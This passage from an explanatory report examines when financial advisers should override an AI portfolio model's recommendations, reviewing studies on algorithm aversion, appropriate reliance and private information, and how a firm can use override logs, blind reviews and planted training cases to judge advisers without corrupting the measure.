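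An adviser's involvement can therefore make a client more likely to act on a recommendation even if the adviser adds nothing to it. In the German experiment this helped customers, because the advice was fairly good. Yang and colleagues estimate that payoffs were 45% higher in the banker group, but this does not mean 45% more money, because they measured payoffs on a logarithmic scale that gives enormous weight to total losses. They also warn that the same trust would do harm if the advice were bad. The 62-year-old client in the invented case might ignore a website that told her to put 70% in equities, but do it if her adviser passed on the same figure.

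The study has a more basic limit as evidence on overrides, because the bankers saw the same seven facts as the AI and advised a "typical" customer, so none of them could learn anything like the house purchase. They also earned money for accuracy, not for selling a product. The experiment shows roughly what happens when professionals second-guess a model using only the information it had, which is when they have least to offer. The bankers made recommendations before seeing the AI's rating, but no customers received them, so the experiment cannot show whether customers would have done better or worse with ordinary advice.

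### Errors that people have seen

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. They found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even when it performed better than a person. Later experiments have had mixed results, and in some of them people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's.

Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, used a game to test how people respond when an algorithm makes a mistake. Players ran a lemonade stand and chose how many cups to make each day, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and could switch to it. The advice was perfect for several days. On day 7 the algorithm recommended making ten cups, the maximum, and nobody bought any. Fewer players took the advice after this failure, but the drop was substantially smaller among those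 who had received a fuller explanation with it, such as a list of the data behind it or a statement that the algorithm was 90% certain.

Overriding more often after an error can also be sensible. Suppose an adviser passes on a recommendation to hold 70% in shares, shares fall, and the client has to sell at a loss to buy a house. An adviser who then asks every client about large purchases, and overrides where necessary, has learned from the mistake. One who cuts shares for everyone disadvantages the other clients because of one gap in the fact-find.

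### Information the model lacks

The best reason to override is that the adviser knows something the model does not. The difficulty is to give that knowledge the right weight. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, describe a habit they call naïve advice weighting, in which people take an average of their own prediction and the algorithm's:

final figure = w × model's figure + (1 − w) × own figure

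People give an algorithm's recommendation roughly the same weight whether or not they have valuable private information. According to *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, people who do this rely on the algorithm too much when their own insight is worth more and too little when it is worth less.

Suppose an adviser always recommends the midpoint between the model's figure and their own, so w is 0.5. For the client with the house, the model recommends 70% in equities, the adviser's own figure is 45%, and the adviser recommends 57.5%, or £287,500. Setting aside £180,000 for the house leaves £320,000, so nearly 90% of her long-term money would be in equities. The adviser should have recommended 45%. For the next client, the model again recommends 70%, and the adviser has no special information, only a vague feeling that 50% would be safer. The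 adviser recommends 60%, despite having no good reason to depart from 70%.

People may also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who imperfectly combines private information with an AI's recommendation. In this framework, the AI's value depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. An adviser who reads the fact-find, settles on about 70%, and then sees that the model also recommends 70% may feel much more confident. But if the model used the same fact-find, its agreement is weak evidence, and both figures leave out the house because the fact-find doesn't mention it.

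Another error is trusting one's own judgment too much. In an experiment on fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions, mostly because they overestimated how precise their own information was, and less because they distrusted the AI. Showing advisers how often their own hunches have been wrong might therefore help more than persuading them that the model is good. The best policy in that experiment was to automate the cases where the AI's confidence was high and leave the rest to people. This would be dangerous in financial advice, because a portfolio model can assign high confidence to a recommendation without any information about the client's plans.

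### Reputation

People may also override a model to look skilled. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows that this can happen even if everyone is rational. In the paper's theoretical model, a worker predicts one of two equally likely outcomes after seeing an algorithm's prediction. Half of workers are more accurate than the algorithm and half are less accurate. Workers know which type they are, but their manager does not. The manager sees both predictions and the outcome, and the worker wants to appear skilled to the manager.

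Suppose skilled workers are right 80% of the time on their own, the algorithm 70% and unskilled workers 60%. The firm would do best if skilled workers used their own judgment and unskilled workers always followed the algorithm.

| What the manager sees | Chance that the worker is skilled |
|---|---|
| Worker followed the algorithm, and it was right | 44% |
| Worker followed the algorithm, and it was wrong | 17% |
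| Worker overrode the algorithm, rightly or wrongly | 100% |

The first figure comes from comparing how often each type of worker ends up in that row. A skilled worker and the algorithm are both right 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time. An unskilled worker who always follows the algorithm is right 70% of the time. The chance that the worker is skilled is therefore 56/(56 + 70), or 44%. The last row is 100% because only skilled workers override the algorithm, so a worker who overrides it must be skilled even if the override is wrong.

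This arrangement cannot last, because unskilled workers could pass as skilled by overriding. As more of them do so, an override becomes weaker evidence of skill. Weitzner finds an equilibrium in which skilled workers always use their own judgment and unskilled workers sometimes override. With the figures above, unskilled workers override in about 89% of the cases where they privately disagree with the algorithm, which cuts their accuracy from 70% to about 61%. Average accuracy across both types is then a little under 71%, compared with 75% if unskilled workers had followed the algorithm. The firm therefore gets almost no benefit from having people supervise the algorithm, which is 70% accurate on its own.

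Weitzner shows that without the algorithm, both types of worker can do best by honestly reporting what they think, since the manager judges them only on accuracy. The incentive to override arises because the manager can compare the worker's answer with the algorithm's. An override log makes this comparison possible. An adviser who never overrides the model might reasonably worry that the firm will question why it needs the adviser. That worry counteracts the fear of getting into trouble for overriding, which pushes advisers to accept the model's recommendations.

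Weitzner's paper is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens. He cites one study in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations, so the pressure could also come from clients. His model predicts more needless overriding when the algorithm is less accurate, which would be a concern for models that forecast markets. But advisers often know they are acting on a fact, and a manager who reads a specific reason in the log has more information than the manager in Weitzner's model, who sees only the override.

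### Advisers' beliefs and pay

Some overrides reflect what the adviser sincerely believes about investing. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared Canadian advisers' personal portfolios with their clients'. Advisers mostly invested their own money as they advised their clients to. They traded often, chased past returns, held too few kinds of investment and preferred expensive, actively managed funds. After fees, their own returns trailed the market by roughly 3% a year, about as much as their clients' did. They kept investing this way after they left the industry and had no clients to sell to.

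Although the study did not involve overrides of a model, it suggests that an adviser with these beliefs may replace a model's choice of a cheap index fund with an expensive active fund and give an honest reason. A reviewer looking for a conflict of interest might find none, because the adviser would buy the same fund with their own money. Removing commissions would not change the adviser's mind. The firm would need evidence about the fund itself, such as its costs and record.

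Pay can still distort advice. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, cite research suggesting that advisers may have an incentive to recommend more trades than necessary to earn commissions. It is hard to tell whether an override reflects belief or pay when both favour the same choice, as when an adviser admires active funds and also earns more from them. Overrides that cost the adviser money are easier to interpret. For example, an adviser who earns a percentage of invested assets is unlikely to be motivated by income when moving £180,000 into a cash account that pays no fee.

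### Overrides outside financial advice

Field studies of other professions have found that overrides produce poor results on average. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers saw a recommendation based on the test but could hire someone else. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who more often hired against the test's recommendations had workers who left sooner.

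A manager who overrides a hiring test might argue that the test predicts how long people stay, while the manager wanted someone good at the job. Advisers can make the same defence. If an adviser overrides the model so that a client has cash ready for a house, the override is not a mistake just because it lowers the expected return, and a study that scored it on returns would be measuring the wrong thing.

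Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. As in bank lending, some outcomes are missing, because nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Weitzner reports that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. An average across all judges would have hidden the better 10%. Letting every judge override the algorithm would produce more bad decisions than good ones, but a ban on overrides would also remove the improvements that some judges make.

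Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a system that recommended which products to stock. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, hurting it for older products but improving it for those whose sales were still growing. A plausible reason is that the system has little sales history for new products, so a merchant's knowledge of the market is more useful.

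Private information explains much of this pattern. Similarly, in an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. But such information does not always improve decisions. A hiring manager who interviews an applicant also learns things the test cannot measure, and some of them, such as whether the two get along, may poorly predict how long the applicant will stay.

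The house purchase is a better reason for an override than an interviewer's impression, because it is a definite fact that clearly affects how much the client can keep in shares. An adviser's sense that a client "seems nervous" is more like the interviewer's impression. It could be valuable, but the adviser should check it, for example by asking the client how she reacted the last time her investments fell. Advisers also get much slower feedback than a merchant, who sees within months whether a part has sold.

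### Investors who overrule a robo-adviser

Researchers have more often studied investors who overrule software that manages their own money than advisers who overrule a model. These experiments provide little direct evidence about advisers, who have training and legal duties and handle someone else's savings, but they do show what investors lose by overriding the software when it is right.

Lambrecht and colleagues ran a ten-week experiment in Britain with 742 people, each of whom had £50 to invest. One group invested alone. Another received weekly recommendations based on each person's attitude to risk. For a third, software carried out the recommendations automatically, but investors could overrule it. The researchers measured losses in certainty equivalents, the guaranteed sums that investors would value as highly as their risky portfolios. Compared with the best possible choices, people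 investing alone lost £10.00, those with recommendations £5.37 and those with automatic investment £2.55.

Much of the gap between the last two groups came from inaction. Investors who only received recommendations adjusted their portfolios in the right direction in 40% of weeks. Those with automatic investment had to act to disagree, and they moved to a worse portfolio in about 10% of weeks.

One temptation was an asset called D, which nobody should have bought. For every £100 invested, it paid £120 in two of the three market states and £36 in the third. A mix of the other three assets (40% in A and 30% each in B and C) paid more in every state: £123 in the first two and £42 in the third. But D looked better than any other single asset in two of the three states, and one participant emailed the researchers to say that it was "clearly the most attractive of the choices" and that they would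 overrule the software from then on.

Investors with automatic investment also strayed further from the recommendations after a week in which every risky asset had lost money. This finding is exploratory, and the group that only received recommendations showed no significant effect. The experiment could not have found that overrides help, because the researchers designed the software to make the best choice for each investor's measured attitude to risk. Investors also had no outside needs, such as buying a house, that might have justified an override.

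In a noisy market, investors can easily misjudge a good algorithm. Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, had 409 participants, mostly students at the University of Pisa, trade three fictitious stocks for three weeks. Participants traded alone for one week and with an algorithm for another, then chose between the two for the third. Most declined the algorithm, even though participants had traded better with one. They were more willing to adopt an algorithm they could override.

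The best algorithm in that market was right only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for doing nothing. Over 30 independent decisions, an algorithm that good would have about a one-in-four chance of being wrong more often than right. Participants relied heavily on such short runs, and those who had been lucky when trading alone were less likely to adopt the algorithm. An adviser who starts overriding a portfolio model after one bad quarter could also be judging it on too short a run.

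Clients also depart from the advice they receive. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed them either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio that GPT models had produced in spring 2024. About 37% of the difference between the two portfolios carried through to participants' final choices. About 81% of participants changed their portfolios, nearly all of them towards the recommendation, but on average they moved only about halfway. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

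No adviser took part in that experiment, and the German results suggest that clients might follow a person more closely. Still, a client who holds 20% in equities and is advised to hold 45% may well move only to around 30%. A firm that judges an adviser's override by the client's final portfolio is also judging the client's decision.

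## What the log can show about advisers and models

A careful adviser and one who overrides on hunches can have the same override rate, so a firm needs other measures to judge whether its advisers' overrides are good.

### Two groups with the same override rate

In this invented example, each group receives 1,000 recommendations and overrides 60. Of each group's 1,000 recommendations, 100 are flawed, meaning they don't suit the client given the facts an adviser could reasonably have found out.

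| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed recommendations overridden | 30 | 55 |
| Sound recommendations overridden | 30 | 5 |
| Override rate | 60/1,000 = 6% | 60/1,000 = 6% |
| Share of flawed recommendations caught | 30/100 = 30% | 55/100 = 55% |
| Share of sound recommendations overridden | 30/900 = 3.3% | 5/900 = 0.6% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 30/60 = 50% | 55/60 = 92% |

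If accepting a flawed recommendation does as much harm as overriding a sound one, the first group's overrides have no net benefit. Its advisers accept 70 flawed recommendations and override 30 sound ones, so 100 clients get bad advice, the same number as if the advisers had accepted every recommendation. In the second group, 50 clients get bad advice.

This count is valid only if every override corrects the flaw. An adviser who chooses a figure halfway between the model's 70% and the correct 45% has caught the problem but still gives poor advice, so a firm should also judge the final advice.

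Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured it. Thirteen reported over-reliance, the rate at which people follow wrong advice, which here is 70% for the first group and 45% for the second. Eight reported under-reliance, the rate at which people reject right advice, which is 3.3% and 0.6% in the table. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, but that rate is 94% for both groups here, so it doesn't distinguish them. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they offer no benchmark for licensed advisers.

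A single score for appropriate reliance can also mislead. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%).

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two sources of loss: relying on the AI too much or too little overall, and relying on it in the wrong cases. In a simplified version for the two groups, a perfect adviser would override exactly the 100 flawed recommendations. With only 60 overrides, an adviser could catch at most 60 flaws and would miss the other 40, so both groups lose 40 cases by overriding too rarely. The first group loses another 60 by overriding in the wrong cases, and the second loses only 10. The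 first group mainly needs help telling good recommendations from bad ones, and urging it to override more could make things worse.

The full method requires the adviser's own judgment from before seeing the model's. So does a popular pair of measures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out as formulas. In plainer words, they are:

relative AI reliance = switched to right advice ÷ (switched to right advice + kept own wrong answer)

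relative self-reliance = kept own right answer ÷ (kept own right answer + switched to wrong advice)

A firm that asks advisers for a provisional range could calculate both measures, but they cover only cases where the adviser and the model first disagree and one of them is right. With the 62-year-old client, the adviser's morning range of 65% to 75% agreed with the model's 70%, and it emerged that both were wrong only when the client mentioned the house. Both measures would therefore leave out this override, which is one of the most valuable in the log.

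### Finding out which recommendations were flawed

The log does not record which recommendations were flawed, so someone has to assess them separately. One method is a blind second review, in which another adviser judges the recommendation without knowing how the first responded or how the investments performed. The reviewer should see only the model's proposal at first, because a second portfolio next to it would reveal an override. The reviewer also needs to know what the client said, because a flawed recommendation can look sound without that information. A recording of the conversation that stops before the first adviser answers would provide it.

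Reviewers often disagree, even with agreed criteria. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), three clinicians judged drug alerts from a Korean emergency department. Their agreement on whether doctors had responded appropriately had a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports a kappa of 0.93 for 300 overrides, with reviewers who didn't know each prescriber's override rate. That study covered only drugs that can harm the kidneys, which may have made agreement easier. Suitability is a broad judgment, so an advice firm should probably expect agreement closer to the lower figure, and should have two people review at least some of the same cases.

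Reviewers can also agree with each other and still be too lenient. In *Financial advice* (2017), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) re-examined 160 client files that ten advice firms had already audited. The firms' auditors reached the same findings as ASIC on 18% of the files, and in all of those neither found anything wrong. The auditors found some of the problems in 57% of the files and missed all of them in the remaining 25%. Having an outsider review a few cases a year would give a firm some idea of how much its own reviewers miss.

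To estimate the share of flaws that advisers catch, the firm needs to review a random sample of acceptances as well as the overrides. Suppose it reviews all 60 of the second group's overrides and a random tenth of its 940 acceptances, and finds 55 flawed recommendations among the overrides and 4 among the 94 acceptances. Each sampled acceptance stands for ten, so the 4 flaws represent about 40 among all the acceptances. The estimate is therefore that advisers caught 55 of 95 flaws, or 58%, which is close to the true 55%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 55 of 59, or 93%.

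The sample still gives only a rough comparison. On average it would contain 7 flawed acceptances from the first group and 4.5 from the second, but there is about a one-in-four chance that the first group would contribute no more than the second. The firm can't replace this sample with one picked for signs of trouble. ASIC's *Review of SMSF establishment advice* (2025), for example, used risk indicators to select 100 files on setting up self-managed retirement funds, so it can't show how common bad advice is.

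If a firm plants test cases, it doesn't have to judge flaws after the event, because it put them there itself. Airports test baggage screeners this way by projecting images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted threats. At many airports, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

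An advice firm should test advisers with deliberately flawed recommendations only in training, using fictional clients, because a planted flaw in live work could reach a real client. For example, a trainer might supply a fact-find that lists no planned withdrawals and a meeting transcript in which the client mentions plans to buy a house. The test set must also include plenty of sound recommendations, or an adviser who rejects everything will get full marks.

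Test scores probably overstate how well advisers catch flawed recommendations at work. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the airport's planted images, they judged about a third to be unrealistic in some way, such as showing a gun where no terrorist would hide it. An adviser who recognizes a case as artificial knows to look for a flaw. People also catch a smaller share of problems when problems are rarer, so advisers who catch most flaws in a test where half the cases are flawed may catch a much smaller share at work, where one in ten is. A low score isn't always the adviser's fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poorly designed interfaces and too little time among the things that stop people from noticing problems.

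### The missing comparison

A review can establish whether an override was justified. Whether it left the client better off is a separate question. For n overridden recommendations, the average difference is

Δ = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(adviser) − Yᵢ(model)]

where Yᵢ(adviser) is client i's result with the adviser's recommendation and Yᵢ(model) is the result the same client would have had with the model's. Nobody observes the second result, because the client received only one recommendation.

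A firm can use market prices to calculate what the model's rejected portfolio would have returned. But prices do not show whether the client would have accepted 70% in equities, or would have sold everything at the bottom of a market fall. A good return also would not have made the portfolio suitable for someone about to buy a house.

A tempting shortcut is to compare the clients whose recommendations advisers overrode with the clients whose recommendations they accepted. That comparison mixes two things:

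observed gap = effect of the overrides + difference between the clients

Suppose clients whose advisers overrode the model earned 3%, while clients whose advisers followed it earned 5%. Market prices show that the rejected portfolios would have earned 4%, so the overrides lowered returns by 1 percentage point. The other point of the gap arises because the model had already proposed more cautious portfolios for the first group. Comparing the two groups could also hide a benefit of overriding if advisers mostly override for clients whose prospects were already poor.

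The problem is harder in bail decisions, where some outcomes are missing altogether. To address it, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendation in a random selection of hearings. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 25% when the judge had. Seeing it did not make the decisions measurably more accurate. Following the algorithm every time would have tended to make them worse, largely because it recommended cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble, so the judge's frequent disagreement was not a fault.

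An advice firm could run a similar trial by hiding the model's output in a random half of cases. Clients shouldn't know which half they are in, because the German savings bank experiment found that people follow advice more readily when they know a banker was involved. The trial would be a useful measure of what the model adds to the advisers, but it would not isolate the effect of their overrides.

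The overrides themselves can't be randomised. FICO suggests that lenders with many high-side overrides approve a small portion of those applicants to see whether they repay, but an adviser can't recommend 70% in equities to a client who needs the money soon just to learn the outcome.

Statistical adjustment is also limited here. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who see information that the records lack. Without further assumptions, the analysis can then give only a range of possible answers. A single figure requires an assumption such as that, among cases with the same recorded facts, chance determines which ones have a known outcome. Overrides based on something the client said in a meeting break that assumption.

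The choice of end date distorts the average outcome of overrides when it is judged in hindsight, because one good or bad year for shares can determine whether cautious overrides look wise. Sixty overrides in the same year aren't sixty independent tests, because the same market affected all of them.

### What small numbers can't show

An adviser who overrides none of 40 recommendations may still have a true override rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of that record is (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7%, so the record is compatible with a rate slightly above that of the two groups. The rule of three, a well-known shortcut, divides 3 by the number of cases and gives 7.5%.

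Drug researchers use the rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that they should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for cases. For an adviser with no overrides, that means checking for unanswered recommendations and for inputs changed just before an acceptance.

In a large firm, some advisers will have no overrides in the log by chance. If 100 advisers each have a true override rate of 6% and receive 40 recommendations, about eight of them will have no overrides.

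The share of flaws caught is even less certain for one person. An adviser who receives 40 recommendations will see about four flawed ones. If the adviser catches two of the four, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 7% to 93%. A firm should therefore calculate this figure for teams or over several years, and use planted cases to assess an individual.

### Patterns worth checking

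A reviewer can find some problems in the log without judging each recommendation. The following checks can all raise false alarms, so they are best used to choose files for a person to read.

**Copied reasons.** Software can easily find the same sentence in 20 entries. The repetition may be innocent if a fund closed and 20 clients needed a replacement. It is more worrying when the reason is personal, such as "client is nervous about markets". If a language model drafts the reasons, they may all be worded differently, so the firm should compare the facts in them instead, because reasons with no facts about the client are as uninformative as copies.

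An adviser who accepts a recommendation in four seconds can't have read a three-page report in that time, but may have read it earlier in another program. A firm can test whether speed matters by comparing the share of flawed recommendations among fast and slow acceptances in its random sample. If the shares are about the same, the firm doesn't need to treat fast acceptances as a concern.

**Overrides that favour higher-fee products.** For each override, the firm compares what it earned from the adviser's proposal with what it would have earned from the model's. Suppose 20 overrides changed the fee, and it rose in 16 of them. If rises and falls were equally likely, 16 or more rises would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time. But they may not be equally likely. If the model always picks the cheapest fund, for example, any override that changes the fee will raise it. The reasons on file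 then matter more than the count. In 27 files from its 2025 review, ASIC was concerned that the client might be worse off. In 24 of them, it was also concerned that the adviser had not put the client's interests first.

**Differences between client groups.** Suppose advisers override 9% of recommendations to women and 5% of those to men. The advisers may be treating women differently, or the model may give women worse recommendations, perhaps because it handles career breaks badly, which careful advisers then correct. To distinguish these explanations, the firm can compare how often recommendations to each group were flawed and what share of the flawed ones advisers caught. The firm needs to make the same comparison even when override rates are equal.

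### Feeding overrides back into the model

Adding a missing question to the fact-find is a safe use of overrides, provided that the model uses the answer. Training the model to imitate advisers is much riskier. Suppose the firm treats every final recommendation from the first group as correct. Its training data then include 30 sound recommendations that advisers changed for the worse and 70 flawed ones that they accepted. That is 100 wrong answers in 1,000, as many as the model produced by itself. The second group's data would contain 50. The accepted flaws are more insidious, since advisers may have agreed only because the model proposed them. The model would then be trained on its own mistakes, marked as correct because a human approved them.

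A model trained on overrides can learn the wrong rule even when the overrides are correct. Suppose an adviser lowers a client's equity allocation to 45% because the client is buying a house, but the model has no field for a house purchase. The training data then contain only a 62-year-old with £500,000 in risk band 6 who received 45% in equities. The model may learn to recommend less in equities to clients of that age and wealth who aren't buying a house.

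*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes a more careful approach that combines experts' decisions with observed outcomes. In simulations it did best in every case except one, which the researchers call its failure mode. Experts can be consistent and still be wrong, so a model trained on overrides by the Canadian advisers, for example, would learn their preference for expensive active funds. A firm should train only on overrides that a blind reviewer has confirmed, and test the new version on cases left out of the training data.

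### Recommendations for advisers who may not follow them

A log also shows how often advisers follow each kind of recommendation, and designers can take that into account. In the framework of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, what happens in practice is a mixture:

effective policy = θ × model's policy + (1 − θ) × usual practice

Here θ is the chance that the person follows the model, and a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The designer recommends the policy that works best after allowing for θ. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that when the designer ignores θ and decisions come in sequence, even rare departures can make the outcome far worse than either the model's plan or the old practice would have produced.

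An invented example shows why. One plan keeps the client's house money in a bond fund and moves it to cash six months before the purchase. It gains £6,000 if the adviser makes the move, and loses £20,000 if the adviser doesn't and bond prices fall. A fixed-term deposit gains £3,000 and needs no second step. If bond prices are sure to fall, the two-step plan is better only when

6,000θ − 20,000(1 − θ) > 3,000

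which requires θ above about 88%. If the log shows that advisers act on such prompts 80% of the time, the model should recommend the deposit.

The same idea could go badly wrong if a designer expected advisers to trim the model's figures and so had it propose 80% in equities to get the client to 70%. An adviser who trusted the model would then pass on unsuitable advice. Every recommendation has to suit the client as it stands, so a designer can use θ to choose between suitable options but not to exaggerate the figures.

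Another approach is to give advisers information they can combine with their own. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reports an experiment in which people did better with recommendations designed to complement their knowledge than with ones designed to automate the decision. For the 62-year-old client, the screen might show "70%, assuming no large withdrawals in the next five years", which would prompt the adviser to ask whether the client plans any.

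More agreement with the model need not be the goal. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that outcomes improved when workers had access to an algorithm's risk scores, even though they did not investigate the children with the highest scores more often. The workers made better choices by using other information. A manager who measured only agreement would have concluded that they were ignoring the tool.

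### Why target rates corrupt the measure

Advisers can move their override rates towards a target by giving worse advice. Suppose a firm decides that 6% is a healthy rate and expects every adviser to stay near it. An adviser who has overridden only two of 100 recommendations by December can reach that rate by changing four clients from 70% in equities to 64%. Another, already at 10%, can lower the rate by accepting the next flawed recommendation or altering the inputs until the model recommends what the adviser wants.

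The better measures fail in the same way if a firm uses only one of them. If 100 recommendations are flawed, an adviser who overrides only the ten most obvious is right every time but catches 10% of the flaws. An adviser who overrides every recommendation catches all the flaws but also rejects the sound advice. Using both measures makes them harder to game, but anyone with enough at stake can also alter the evidence. In its 2017 review, ASIC was concerned that client files had been changed after an audit to resolve the problems the auditor had found.

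There is also no correct override rate to aim for, because the right rate depends on how good the model is. In the Korean emergency department, Park's reviewers found that only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically relevant. They counted 355 overrides and judged 340 of them justified. A 10% ceiling on overrides would have made doctors follow more than 300 irrelevant alerts. The hospital's log also understated the rate. It classed 182 of the alerts as not overridden, but at least 155 of those were overrides, often cases where a doctor had deleted the order and then entered it again.

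The EDPS defines effective oversight by its tangible, positive impact on outcomes, which an override rate does not measure. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating. FICO notes that rising overrides can mean that staff are losing confidence in a model, and a fall might mean that someone has fixed the fact-find or that advisers have stopped reading the recommendations. A firm that wants a target could set one for its reviewers, such as reviewing 100 randomly chosen acceptances a year, because advisers can't help meet it by changing what they tell clients.
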